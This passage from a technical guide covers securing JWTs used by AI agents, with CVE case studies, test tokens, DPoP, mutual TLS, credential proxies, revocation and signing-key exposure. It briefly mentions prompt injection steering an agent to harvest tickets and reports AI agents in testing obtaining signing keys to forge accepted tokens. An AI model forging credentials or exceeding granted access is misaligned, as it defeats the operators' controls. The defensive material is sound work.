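jose-swift, a library for Apple's Swift language, reported every such token as valid before it had looked at a key. OSV's *GHSA-88q6-jcjg-hvmw* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all of the library's verification functions as affected. The Python library Authlib used to reject unsigned tokens and then stopped. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-28802*, someone upgraded from version 1.5.2 to 1.6.0 without changing the application, and an unsigned token in the existing tests suddenly passed. Nothing in the release notes made it obvious that applications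 now had to exclude "none" themselves.

Some programs block "none" by comparing alg with a list of forbidden values. Sheffer and colleagues describe programs that did this with a case-sensitive comparison but ignored case elsewhere, so "nOnE" got past the list and was still treated as "none". A list of permitted values avoids the problem. If the gateway accepts only the exact string "ES256", it rejects "none" however it is capitalized.

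In the other version of this mistake, called algorithm confusion, the verifier uses a public key as a shared secret. If a token's header names HS256 and the library uses the issuer's public ES256 or RS256 key as the HS256 secret, anyone with that key can create tokens that verify.

vuln.today's *PyJWT CVE-2026-48526* (2026) reports that PyJWT, another Python library, had this flaw. It affected applications that allowed both shared-secret and key-pair algorithms. A company might allow both while it moves from HS256 to ES256, then forget to remove HS256. A gateway that allowed only ES256 would not have been affected.

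*CVE-2026-44699 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a worse variant in the C library LibJWT. Entries in a key set can omit the key's algorithm. When an RSA key had no stated algorithm, LibJWT accepted it for an HS256 token and ran the calculation with an empty key, so an attacker needed no secret. Applications were at risk if they loaded such keys and took the algorithm from the token's header, for instance in the code that looks up the kid.

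Tying the algorithm to the key fixes all these cases. Sheffer and colleagues require that each key be used with exactly one algorithm and that the software check this during verification. The company can state the algorithm in every entry of its key set and configure the gateway to accept only ES256. While the company moves from HS256 to ES256, the gateway should accept HS256 only with the old secret and ES256 only with the new public key.

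### Missing and unreadable claims

The Rust library jsonwebtoken had a flaw that removed only the time limits. NVD's *CVE-2026-25537 Detail* explains how it worked. If a time claim had the wrong data type, such as text instead of a number, the library marked it as unreadable and then handled it as if it were missing. Unless the application had declared the claim mandatory, the library skipped the check:

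```
"nbf": 1791363600        a number: the library checks the start time
"nbf": "1791363600"      text: affected versions skip the check
```

Agent-17 could not have used this flaw by adding quotation marks to its own token, because that would invalidate the signature. An attacker would need a validly signed token with a malformed time claim, for example from an issuer that lets clients request a start time and copies their value into the token without checking its type. Someone with the signing key could also make such a token, but could just as easily write a correct one that lasts for years. The flaw's severity score of 5.5 does not account for these requirements. The score is fairly low mainly because GitHub, which assigned it, rated the possible damage as limited.

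An honest mistake is a more likely cause of trouble. For example, a software update might make the issuer write all times as text. Every token would still work, so the company would see no errors, but agent-17 could start before 09:00. If the gateway didn't require exp either, the agent could also continue after 13:00, and a copy of its token would never expire. Requiring both nbf and exp prevents this even in affected versions, because the library then rejects any token in which it treats either claim as missing.

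The company needs the same rule for the claims that it checks in its own code. In JavaScript, for example, comparing a number with a missing value always gives "false". The two lines below seem to mean the same, but if the quota claim is missing, the gateway never refuses with the first and always refuses with the second:

```
if (n > claims.max_requests_per_hour)    refuse();
if (!(n <= claims.max_requests_per_hour)) refuse();
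```

It is clearer to check first that the claim exists and is a positive whole number. Command-line scripts can have the same problem. Anthropic warns that jq, a common tool for reading JSON, can print "null" for a missing claim and still report success, so a script might continue with a user called "null". The -e option makes jq report an error instead.

The company can use this table to search its systems for the affected libraries:

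| Library | Affected versions | Severity | When an application is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibJWT (C) | 3.0.0 to 3.3.2 | 9.1, critical | It loads RSA keys without a stated algorithm and follows the token's header |
| jose-swift (Swift) | Up to 6.0.1 | 8.8, high | It uses any of the library's verification functions |
| Authlib (Python) | 1.6.0 to at least 1.6.5 | 7.7, high; Red Hat gives 9.1 | It does not exclude "none" itself |
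| PyJWT (Python) | Before 2.13.0 | 7.4, high | It allows both shared-secret and key-pair algorithms |
| jsonwebtoken (Rust) | Before 10.3.0 | 5.5, medium | It does not declare the time claims mandatory |

The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little. A flaw with a medium score can also be more serious for a particular company, for example if it removes the time window and that window is the main limit on the company's tokens.

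### Accepting a token for another customer or purpose

A token can be unexpired and correctly signed but belong to someone else, which is common when one issuer serves many customers. Anthropic gives an example in its documentation for Claude Tag, which provides agents in Slack. When one of these agents calls a customer's system, it presents a signed token that names the agent and its organization. All organizations share one issuer, and all tokens for Amazon's cloud service AWS have the same audience.

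Suppose two companies, A and B, both use Claude Tag with AWS. A token from B's agent also has the right signature, issuer, audience and expiry for A's systems. Only the subject claim or a separate tenant claim shows that it belongs to B. If A doesn't check either, B's agent can use A's cloud account. Anthropic tells customers to write this check themselves because libraries do not include it.

The safest rule lists the exact subject of every agent that may have access. A company can also accept every subject that starts with its own organization's prefix, but this admits any agent that someone in the organization creates later. An incomplete prefix can also admit other organizations. If an organization's identifier were org_12, a rule whose prefix ended at "org/org_12" would also accept subjects from org_123. Anthropic's prefix therefore continues with "/agent/", and since identifiers cannot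 contain a slash, it matches only one organization.

The audience of a Claude Code session token is the customer's own environment, so the audience check rejects other customers' tokens. However, Anthropic uses the same key set to sign other tokens for that environment, including "work orders", each of which authorizes the start of a single runner, the program that hosts sessions. Because a work order also has a valid signature, a service that skips the role check might accept it as proof of a running session.

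Repeated use of a token can be legitimate. Claude Tag uses the same token for about five minutes, so many of its requests carry the same jti. Agent-17 uses one token for hundreds of requests. A gateway should reject a repeated jti only if the token allows a single request, like the one for deleting ticket 8841.

Even if the token belongs to the right customer and has the right purpose, the verifier still has to check that its scope covers the request. JFrog (2026) reported that Artifactory, its system for storing software packages, checked a token's signature and issuer but not its scope. The flaw, CVE-2026-42016, affected self-hosted versions before 7.133.11 and has a severity score of 8.1. A similar mistake at the ticket gateway would let agent-17 delete tickets with a read-only token. The audience and time checks would not prevent this, because the agent would be using its own valid token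 at the right service and within its permitted hours.

When a check fails, Anthropic advises that the gateway return a generic error that does not repeat the token. The log should contain the subject and the decision, which are enough for an investigation, but never the token.

### What the IETF's revised advice adds

The IETF published its current best practices for JWTs, RFC 8725, in February 2020. Sheffer and colleagues, who also wrote that document, are preparing its replacement. It keeps the existing advice on "none" and algorithm confusion and adds protection against several newer attacks:

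| New or expanded advice | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Compare alg with a list of permitted values | Unusual capitals get past a list of forbidden values |
| Accept "none" only if the application explicitly asks for it | Libraries accept unsigned tokens by default |
| Distinguish signed tokens from encrypted ones | A program takes successful decryption as proof of origin |
| Refuse tokens with characters that the usual format does not allow | Two parts of a program read different claims from the same text |
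| Give each kind of token its own typ value | A service accepts a token made for another purpose |
| Distrust key identifiers and key addresses in the header | A token makes the verifier query or contact the wrong system |
| Limit decompressed size and the number of repeated hash calculations | A small encrypted token uses up the verifier's memory or processor time |

The advice on encrypted tokens guards against a mistake that is easy to make. If a service publishes an encryption key, anyone can use it to send the service an encrypted token, so being able to decrypt a token doesn't show who wrote it. Agent-17's gateway can avoid this problem by refusing all encrypted tokens.

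The format problem arises because signed data can also be written as a JSON object, with braces and quotation marks. If a library verifies the JSON form but the application finds the claims by splitting the text at the periods, an attacker may be able to get the library to verify one payload while the application reads another. A JWT in the usual format contains only letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and periods, so the gateway can reject anything else before decoding.

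The type field, typ, should have a specific value like agent-17's "at+jwt", because many kinds of token use a general value such as "JWT". If a company's older tokens have no typ value, requiring one immediately would cause them to be rejected. The company can first refuse only tokens with the wrong value, then require the field once the older tokens have expired.

The revision does not appear to be an RFC yet, but it is in the late stages of approval. Turner (2026) raised only minor points in a security review on 30 July, *IETF Last Call Review of draft-ietf-oauth-rfc8725bis-07*, and later versions contain changes from the IETF steering group's final review. The newest version, draft 10, dates from 21 August 2026 and expires in February 2027 unless a new version or an RFC replaces it.

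A company can follow the draft's advice now, since none of it depends on the draft's status, but it should not assume that its libraries follow the advice. Sheffer and colleagues trace algorithm confusion to a report from 2015, and both PyJWT and LibJWT still had versions of it 11 years later. The draft also has no specific rule about time claims with the wrong data type, so a library could follow the draft and still have the flaw found in jsonwebtoken.

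### Services that renew tokens

An agent with short-lived tokens needs a service that renews them. In OAuth, a program often does this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it trades for new access tokens. The renewal service both verifies tokens and issues them. If it accepts a token that it should reject, it issues a new one with a valid signature, and every other service will accept that new token even if that service's own checks are correct.

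In 2026, a faulty signature check on refresh tokens in Artifactory let ordinary users obtain validly signed administrator tokens. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) rates the flaw at 8.8, and the Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC, lists it as fixed.

At every renewal, the issuer has to check the current policy as well as the refresh token's signature, because the agent's permissions may have changed since the issuer made that token. It then has to build the new token from the current policy, without copying the old claims. Pocket ID, an open-source sign-in service, verified refresh tokens correctly before version 2.6.0 but didn't check whether the user was still authorized, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-43983*. Suppose the issuer for agent-17 had this flaw and an administrator removed the agent's access at 10:00. With 15-minute tokens, access should end by 10:15, but the agent could keep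 renewing until its refresh token expired.

Simultaneous renewals can cause the same problem as simultaneous requests at a quota counter. Some issuers let a program use each refresh token only once, so that a stolen copy stops working after the owner's next renewal. Keycloak offers this option, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-1035* describes a flaw in which several simultaneous renewals could each obtain an access token. Keycloak checked whether the refresh token was unused, then marked it as used in a separate step. As with the quota, the fix is to do both in one uninterruptible step. If a gateway counted requests separately for each access token, this flaw would also multiply the quota.

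In Claude Code, the runner renews the session token before it expires. Session tokens last four hours by default and never more than eight. Programs that Claude starts after a renewal receive the new token, but a program that was already running keeps the old one in its environment, so a long job may fail when that token expires. One session can also use several valid tokens over its lifetime, so a service that wants to count or trace a session's requests should use the session identifier in the token and record the jti only as extra detail.

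Claude Tag requests a new token when a gateway returns status 401. If a gateway returned 401 for an exceeded quota, it would trigger an unnecessary renewal each time, and the new token would fail too. The correct status is 429 for an exceeded quota and 403 for an operation the token does not permit.

### Testing with tokens that must fail

To find these faults, a company needs to test its gateway with a set of faulty tokens, and the test should fail if the gateway accepts any of them. Testing only whether its agents work won't reveal the faults. A test of this kind revealed the flaw in Authlib. The company should repeat the test after every update to the gateway, its libraries or the issuer.

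Each invalid test token should have exactly one fault. If a token for the payroll service has also expired, the gateway may reject it only because it has expired, and the test won't show whether the audience check works. The set also needs a valid token that the gateway must accept, since a gateway that rejects everything would pass all the other tests.

Most of the faulty tokens need a valid signature, so the company needs a test issuer with its own signing key and a test copy of the gateway that accepts that key. The test copy should otherwise have the same settings as the production gateway. The production gateway must never accept the test key, because everyone who runs the tests could then create tokens that work in production. If the ticket servers also check tokens, the company should run the tests against each of them directly.

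| Test token or request | Fault if the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|
| The quota changed from 600 to 60,000 after signing | It reads claims without verifying them |
| No signature, with alg set to "none" in various capitalizations | It accepts unsigned tokens |
| HS256 in the header, with the public key or an empty key as the secret | The token chooses the algorithm |
| A valid ES256 signature from an unknown key | It takes keys from outside the issuer's key set |
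| A signature from a different trusted issuer's key | It keeps all issuers' keys in one pool |
| The JSON form of a signed token | Its library and its own code may read different claims |
| A typ value for another kind of token | It confuses tokens with different purposes |
| An unknown issuer in iss, signed with a trusted key | It does not check the issuer |
| aud missing, or set to the payroll service | It accepts tokens for other services |
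| A client_id or subject from another customer | It treats every customer of the issuer as its own |
| exp two minutes in the past, missing, or written as text | The token can outlast its time window |
| nbf two minutes in the future, missing, or written as text | The token works too early |
| The scope "tickets:read" with a request to delete a ticket | It does not compare the scope with the operation |
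| A request for a host that is not in allowed_hosts | It does not enforce the host list |
| The quota claim missing, negative, or written as text | It ignores a limit that it cannot read |
| A quota of 3, on the fourth request within an hour | It does not count requests |
| A renewal request after an administrator has removed the agent's access | The issuer renews permissions that no longer exist |

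## Stolen tokens: binding a token to its holder and ending it early

A gateway that rejects every faulty token still accepts a stolen one, because a copy is identical to the original. However, the thief has to stay within the token's limits. Someone who copies agent-17's token can read tickets on two servers until 13:00, but adding a scope or raising the quota invalidates the signature. The company can therefore work out the possible loss in advance. Theft of the signing key is far worse, because the thief can then create tokens with any limits.

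### How much a thief can take

Suppose a thief copies the token at a random moment between 09:00 and 13:00. On average, the token has two hours left, enough for 1,200 requests at 600 an hour. In the worst case, the thief copies it just after 09:00 and can make 2,400.

These figures assume an even rate of ten requests a minute. If the gateway instead stores the times of the last 600 requests, the thief can make 600 at once and another 600 after each full hour. With 90 minutes left, that gives 1,200 requests instead of 900, and the average for a four-hour token rises to 1,500. The difference is larger for short tokens. The table shows the average loss if agent-17 makes no requests of its own:

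| Token lifetime | Even rate, 10 a minute | Any 600 within an hour | Bucket, b = 60, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,140 |
| 60 minutes | 300 | 600 | 330 |
| 15 minutes | 75 | 600 | 128 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 600 | 83 |

A company that shortens its tokens' lifetimes should therefore also limit bursts of requests, because otherwise a thief can use the whole hourly quota in the first minute. A thief who uses the list operation can take 100 times as many tickets.

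The thief and agent-17 share one request count, so the thief gets only the requests that agent-17 leaves unused. Agent-17 may then receive status 429 even though it has made few requests itself, which is a sign of theft that is easy to monitor.

The timing of a real theft depends on how the token is stolen. Malicious code that starts with the agent copies the token at 09:00, while someone who finds it in last week's log gets a token that has already expired.

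A thief who has only a copy of an access token loses access when it expires, but renewal can extend the loss well beyond one token. Malicious code that stays in the agent's session can read each new token as it arrives, so the loss depends on how long the code goes unnoticed. If the agent works around the clock, three days at 600 requests an hour is 43,200 requests. Even after the company removes the code, the last copied token works until it expires. A thief with the refresh token can also get new access tokens from another machine until the refresh token expires or the issuer cancels it.

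### Why agents' tokens are exposed

Code that an agent runs, such as newly installed packages or scripts the model has written, can often read the same files and environment variables as the agent. This exposes Claude Code's session token, which lasts four hours by default, and Anthropic offers no feed of revoked tokens.

Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, examined how desktop AI programs store credentials for MCP servers on the same machine. Every user of the computer could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Moving an MCP server into a container did not protect the credentials, because "docker inspect" displays the container's environment variables. They also cite the security company GitGuardian's scan of repositories from an MCP server registry, which found at least one secret in 202 repositories,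 or 5.2 percent.

Password-stealing malware, such as Vidar Stealer on Windows and Atomic Stealer on macOS, already searches the folders where these programs keep their settings. Backups may copy the same folders to other machines.

Most of the credentials in this research were API keys, which may work for months or years. A token that expires after four hours is harmless by the next day if it is left in a backup. Expiry gives much less protection against malware that sends the token to an attacker immediately, so the company needs a token that a thief cannot use.

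### DPoP: a signed proof with each request

Holder binding ties a token to a key that never leaves its owner. Whoever presents the token must also prove possession of that key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define how to do this with ordinary HTTP requests. For agent-17 it works like this:

1. The program around the model creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
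2. It asks the issuer for a token and attaches a proof, a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The issuer checks the proof, calculates a SHA-256 fingerprint of the public key and puts it into the access token.
4. For each request to the gateway, the program signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The gateway checks the token as usual, then checks that the proof is valid and comes from the key in the token.

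The fingerprint is in a claim called cnf, short for "confirmation". With the standard's published example key, it looks like this:

```
"cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"}
```

If agent-17 fetches ticket 8841 at 10:20, the payload of its proof could be:

```
{
  "jti": "q8Zt0vLx3RbW5nYd",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://gateway.example.com/tickets/8841",
  "iat": 1791368400,
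  "ath": "(SHA-256 hash of the access token)"
}
```

The client sends the proof in a separate header called DPoP and writes "DPoP" instead of "Bearer" before the access token. Each proof adds about half a kilobyte to the request. Someone who finds only the token in a log cannot produce the proof.

A thief might also obtain a proof, for instance from a log that records all headers. The gateway's checks limit what that proof can do:

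| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The key's fingerprint matches jkt in the token | The thief signs a proof with another key |
| htm and htu match the request | The thief uses the proof for another operation or address |
| ath matches the token | The thief combines the proof with another token |
| iat is recent | The thief uses an old proof |
| jti is new | The thief uses the same proof twice |

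To detect a repeated jti, the gateway must store each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept the proof. At ten requests a minute and a limit of 60 seconds, that is about ten identifiers for agent-17. Several copies of the gateway need a shared list, as they do for quotas, and Fett and colleagues accept that sharing one is not always feasible. The agent's software must also sign a new proof when it retries a failed request, or the gateway may reject the retry as a repeat.

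The proof covers the request's method and address, but not the request body or anything after a question mark in the address. So a proof for the first page of the ticket list would also work for page 50. Without the check for repeated proofs, a thief could fetch the whole list with one proof while that proof is still recent.

An attacker who briefly controls the agent's machine could prepare proofs for later use by writing future times into them. Code that runs for a few seconds at 09:05 could sign thousands of proofs for the ticket list, dated across the morning, and steal them along with the token. The gateway can prevent this with a nonce, an unpredictable value that it sends to the agent and requires in later proofs. The first request without a nonce fails with status 401, and the agent repeats it with the value it received. After that, the gateway can include new values in its normal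 responses. If the gateway doesn't use nonces, a short token lifetime helps, because the attacker can't calculate the ath value of a token that doesn't exist yet.

The binding also gives no protection if a service ignores it. Software that does not support DPoP skips the cnf claim and accepts the token as an ordinary bearer token. A gateway that supports both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens must refuse a bound token sent under the "Bearer" scheme. The company should add such a request to its set of requests that must be refused, and test it against every other service that accepts the token.

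Refresh tokens need protection too. Fett and colleagues require the issuer to bind a refresh token to the same key if the client has no credentials of its own. Other clients don't need this binding because they already have to identify themselves at each renewal.

### Mutual TLS: a proof with each connection

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) puts the fingerprint of the client's certificate in the access token, again in the cnf claim. The gateway compares this fingerprint with the certificate on the connection and refuses the request if they don't match.

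Binding a token to the agent's certificate needs no separate proofs, so the gateway has no identifiers to store and a thief has no proofs to copy. But the gateway must decide whether to request a certificate before it receives the token, which arrives only after the connection is set up. The agent also has to request new tokens whenever its certificate changes, because the old ones stop working.

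Mutual TLS often runs into problems when another component ends the encrypted connection. If a load balancer does this in front of the gateway, it has to pass on the certificate's details, and Campbell and colleagues do not specify how. If it uses an HTTP header that outsiders can also set, a thief needs only a copy of agent-17's certificate, which is not secret, to use a stolen token. On the agent's side, an outbound proxy that decrypts traffic breaks mutual TLS unless it has the agent's private key. DPoP still works through such a proxy because its proof is an ordinary header.

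Mutual TLS suits a company whose machines already have certificates and connect directly. DPoP is usually easier for agents in sandboxes, whose traffic tends to pass through a proxy.

A service can also tie a token to a network location. When Pluto Security copied a Managed Agents session's proxy token into another container, the proxy rejected it with a 403 status. The firm suspects that the proxy compares the sender's network address with the container named in the request. This kind of check requires no key, but it works only where one operator controls the whole network.

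### When the attacker can use the key

If the private key is in a file next to the token, malware copies both and the binding gives no protection. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing its key, prevents the key from being copied, but code in the agent's environment can still use the module to sign proofs. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code in the client. While the client is online, the attacker can have it sign proofs and then use those proofs on another machine.

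For agent-17, the key should therefore belong to a separate process that the model's scripts cannot control. But if that process signs a proof for any request the scripts send, the scripts can still read every ticket the token permits. The process has to check each request before signing, and if it does that, it might as well hold the token and send the request itself.

### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

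In this design, the agent sends its request without a token. A proxy outside the sandbox decides whether to allow the request and, if so, adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent receives the answer but never the credential. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes such a proxy for the company's sandboxes. Customers write a short program for each host, and the proxy runs it whenever code in the sandbox contacts that host.

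For agent-17, the rules could be:

```
refuse unless host is tickets-eu.example.com
              or tickets-us.example.com
refuse unless method is GET
refuse unless path is /tickets or starts with /tickets/
remove any Authorization header that the agent sent
add "Authorization: Bearer " + token_for(this sandbox)
forward the request to the gateway
```

The proxy's rules can be narrower than the permissions the service itself offers, which is useful if the service has only one API key with full access. The rules can also change during a session. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a sandbox can reach GitHub and a package source while it installs software, and then the proxy blocks all web requests.

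The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to add a header to it. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which lets the proxy present certificates that the sandbox trusts. The proxy's operator can therefore read everything the agent sends through it.

Anthropic's Managed Agents use a similar method for MCP servers. A customer stores credentials in a vault, which never returns them, and names the vault when starting a session. When the agent calls an MCP server, a proxy finds the credential for that server's address and adds it to the request. Pluto Security considers this the platform's strongest security property, because an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal a secret that is not in its sandbox. The agent can still read any secret that a customer puts in an environment variable, a mounted file or the system prompt, and anyone with API access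 to the customer's workspace can use its vaults.

The proxy does not prevent misuse of the permissions themselves. An injected instruction can still make agent-17 request every ticket that mentions a password, and the proxy will add the token to each request. The table compares the three designs for several kinds of attack:

| The attacker | Bearer token in the sandbox | DPoP with the key in the sandbox | Proxy adds the token |
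|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the sandbox's logs or a backup | Uses the token until it expires | Fails, unless the key is there too | Finds no token |
| Runs code in the sandbox for a minute | Uses the token elsewhere until it expires | Does the same after copying the key | Can make requests for that minute |
| Runs code for the whole session | Makes any request the token permits | Makes any request the token permits | Makes any request the proxy's rules permit |

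The rules therefore need as much care as the token's scope. Cloudflare's simplest example adds a secret to every request for github.com, whatever the method or path, so code in that sandbox can do everything the secret allows. A proxy can also accidentally reveal a credential by adding it to a request for a debugging page that repeats the request's headers in its response. A proxy that serves many agents holds all their credentials, which makes it a more valuable target than any single sandbox.

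### Ways to end a token early

Suppose an administrator notices at 10:20 that someone is misusing agent-17's token. If the sandbox uses a credential-adding proxy, removing one rule stops its requests, but a copy of the token leaked from elsewhere still works at the gateway. The signature remains valid until 13:00, so the gateway needs another way to check whether the token has been revoked.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a request that lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active. The issuer has to check the token's signature, its validity period and whether anyone has revoked it. The service must identify itself, because an attacker could otherwise use the issuer to test guessed tokens. It should also send the token in the body of a POST request rather than in the URL, which web servers often log.

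If the gateway checks the token with the issuer on every request, a revocation takes effect at once. But a thousand agents making 600 requests an hour each would cause about 167 calls a second to the issuer, and if the issuer failed, all the agents would stop. The gateway can reduce these calls by storing each answer for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to a minute longer. Richer leaves the choice to each system and suggests that highly sensitive ones store no answers.

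Alternatively, the gateway can keep a list of revoked jti values. The issuer sends new entries to every copy of the gateway, usually within seconds, and each copy deletes an entry once the token has expired. The list stays short, but the company has to build the distribution itself and notice when a copy stops receiving updates. Revoking one identifier also misses other tokens that the thief may have. A cut-off time for each agent covers them all:

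```
refuse if claims.iat < cutoff[claims.sub]
```

With a cut-off of 10:20, the gateway refuses every token issued to agent-17 before then. The company also has to cancel the refresh token, or the thief can use it to get a newer access token that passes the check. Tokens for sub-agents need their own entries if they carry a different sub value.

Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, propose a published list for services that have no such connection to the issuer. The issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits and includes that position in the token:

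```
"status": {"status_list": {
    "idx": 4127,
    "uri": "https://issuer.example.com/status/7"}}
```

A 0 at position 4127 means the token is valid, and a 1 means it is not. The issuer signs the whole row and publishes it. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes, and much less after compression if the issuer has revoked few of them. One download covers all agents, and the issuer does not learn which tokens a service is checking. The IETF has approved the draft, which is in final editing before publication as a standard.

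The delay depends on how long services keep the list. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes. A revocation just after 10:20 appears in the 10:25 list. A gateway that downloaded the old list just before 10:25 and keeps it for five minutes will accept the token until almost 10:30. Looker and colleagues recommend storing the list this way because it spreads the downloads over time. Checking again five minutes after the list's issue time, rather than five minutes after the download, halves the maximum delay.

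Short lifetimes need no list and no extra check at the gateway. The issuer only has to refuse the next renewal. This table compares the methods for agent-17's four hours, with one copy of the gateway and ten requests a minute:

| Method | Longest delay | Requests during the delay | Contact with the issuer | If the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on every request | None | 0 | 2,400 calls | Requests stop at once |
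| Ask, and store answers for a minute | 1 minute | 10 | 240 calls | Requests stop within a minute |
| List of revoked identifiers | A few seconds | About 1 | One message for each revocation | Requests continue, but new revocations do not arrive |
| Status list every 5 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | 50 to 100 | 48 downloads, shared by all agents | Requests continue until the list expires |
| 15-minute tokens | 15 minutes | 150 | 20 tokens | Requests stop within 15 minutes |
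| Four-hour token, no early end | 4 hours | 2,400 | 1 token | Requests continue until 13:00 |

The delays start only when someone revokes the token, which may be hours after the thief copied it. If a token is stolen at 09:10 and the company notices only at 12:50, even checking every request with the issuer prevents just the last ten minutes of misuse before the token expires. A 15-minute token limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the thief cannot read the next token.

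Agent-17's company runs both the issuer and the gateway, so it can combine 15-minute tokens with a cut-off time at the gateway. If the agent is also allowed to delete spam, the gateway could check the token with the issuer before every deletion, because there are only a few each morning and nobody can undo them.

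## What an exposed signing key allows

Short lifetimes, revocation lists and holder binding limit tokens that the issuer made. An attacker who can use the issuer's signing key can make other tokens that pass the signature check, and the gateway then compares each request with limits the attacker chose.

### A forged token for agent-17

Suppose an intruder copies the private key that belongs to key-2026-10. The rest of the token is easy to imitate, because anyone with one genuine token can decode its header and claims. The table compares agent-17's real token with one that the intruder might sign:

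| Claim | Issuer's token | Forged token | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| scope | tickets:read | tickets:read tickets:write tickets:delete | Permission to answer customers and delete tickets |
| allowed_hosts | The two ticket servers | Any host | Every server to which the gateway can forward requests |
| max_requests_per_hour | 600 | 1,000,000 | A quota that never runs out |
| nbf and exp | 09:00 to 13:00 | Any period | Access at night and on later days |
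| jti | tok-5f21 | A new value for each token | A new count wherever the gateway counts by token |
| sub and client_id | agent-17 | Any registered agent | That agent's permissions, and log entries in its name |
| aud | gateway.example.com | Any service that trusts the same key | Access to the payroll service, for example |
| cnf, if tokens are bound | Fingerprint of agent-17's key | Fingerprint of the intruder's own key | The ability to sign valid proofs |

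The gateway can carry out every check correctly and still accept a token forged with the exposed key. Holder binding stops a thief who has a token but not the holder's key. But a forger can create a new key pair, put the public key's fingerprint in the token and sign the proofs with the private key.

Moving the quota from the token into the gateway's settings helps only a little. If the gateway allows each registered agent 600 requests an hour and the company has 40 agents, the intruder can sign a token in each agent's name and make 24,000 requests an hour.

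Forged tokens work only on services that trust the exposed key, so a service that uses a different issuer's keys rejects them. If a company signs all its tokens with one key, a leak of that key exposes all its services.

The forger may also be an AI agent. According to OpenAI, AI agents it was testing in July 2026 obtained signing keys at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and used them to create tokens that services accepted.

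### Why short lifetimes and revocation stop working

The possible loss depends on a different period once the intruder has the key:

```
stolen token: requests = rate * time until the token expires
copied key:   requests = rate * time until verifiers drop the key
```

At ten requests a minute, a thief who copies a five-minute token gets 25 requests on average. An intruder who copies the signing key and goes unnoticed for 30 days gets 432,000 at the same rate. The intruder's total is the same whether the issuer's own tokens last five minutes or four hours. If the gateway rejects any token that lasts longer than 15 minutes, the intruder has to sign a new one every 15 minutes, which takes a computer almost no time.

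The methods for ending a token early also fail against forged tokens. If the gateway has a list of revoked identifiers, the intruder invents a new identifier. If it refuses tokens issued to agent-17 before 10:20, the intruder writes a later issue time. If it checks a published status list, the intruder can point the forged token to an entry marked valid. Even asking the issuer may not help, because the signature and dates are valid and nobody has revoked the token. The issuer can detect the forgery only if it also checks whether it issued that token.

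To end the intruder's access, the company has to make every verifier stop accepting the key. This also invalidates all genuine tokens signed with it.

### Forged tokens are missing from the issuer's log

An intruder with the signing key can sign tokens on their own machine without contacting the issuer, so the issuer's log doesn't record them. If agent-17 received one token at 08:55, the issuer's log shows only that one. The gateway logs the intruder's requests, but under agent-17's name and with a valid signature. The company can detect the forgery by comparing the two logs and finding a token ID (`jti`) at the gateway that the issuer never assigned.

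A nightly comparison would reveal the forgery the next day. The gateway can also check before it forwards a request, if the issuer sends it a record of every new token:

```
record = issued[claims.jti], or refuse
refuse unless record.hash == SHA256(token)
```

The second line is necessary because the intruder could copy the jti from a genuine token. The records take up little space. A thousand agents that each receive 20 tokens in a morning produce 20,000 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 kilobytes. The check fails if the intruder can also write to the records, for instance after taking over the issuer.

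The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) recommends that cloud providers keep such records, and calls the recorded tokens "stateful". Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens as much as possible. The review notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens. It also describes a weaker measure, in which the provider adds proprietary data to its tokens and treats any token without that data as a warning sign. An attacker may notice the data and copy it, so its presence does not prove that a token is genuine.

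The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* reports the South Korean government's findings on Coupang, a large online retailer. A developer who had worked on its login system took a signing key, left the company and forged "electronic access passes". He could keep opening customers' accounts without logging in because Coupang's gateway did not check whether a pass had come from the normal login process.

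The attacker ran tests in January 2025 and began the main attack on 14 April, according to DigitalToday. Coupang reported the breach in November. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* says the company recognized the unusual traffic only after customers complained about a threatening email from the attacker. The privacy regulator put the number of people affected at about 37.5 million. The government's earlier figure of 33.67 million counted visits, including repeat visits, to a page with account details.

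### Four kinds of exposure

An intruder may be able to use a signing key without copying it. Many companies keep the key in a separate signing service, which signs whatever the issuer sends. Someone who takes over the issuer, or steals its login for the signing service, can use the service to sign tokens of their own.

An intruder can also forge tokens without the signing key by adding their own public key to the issuer's published key set, which lists the keys that verifiers trust. The gateway then accepts tokens signed with the matching private key.

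The table compares both situations with a stolen token and a copied signing key:

| Limit | Stolen token | Copied signing key | Access to the signing service | Changed list of trusted keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, hosts, quota and dates in the token | Survive | Fail | Survive only if the service checks them before signing | Fail |
| Holder binding | Survives if the holder's key is safe | Fails | Survives only if the service checks whose key the token names | Fails |
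| Revoking one token or agent | Works once someone notices the theft | Fails | Fails while the intruder can get new tokens | Fails |
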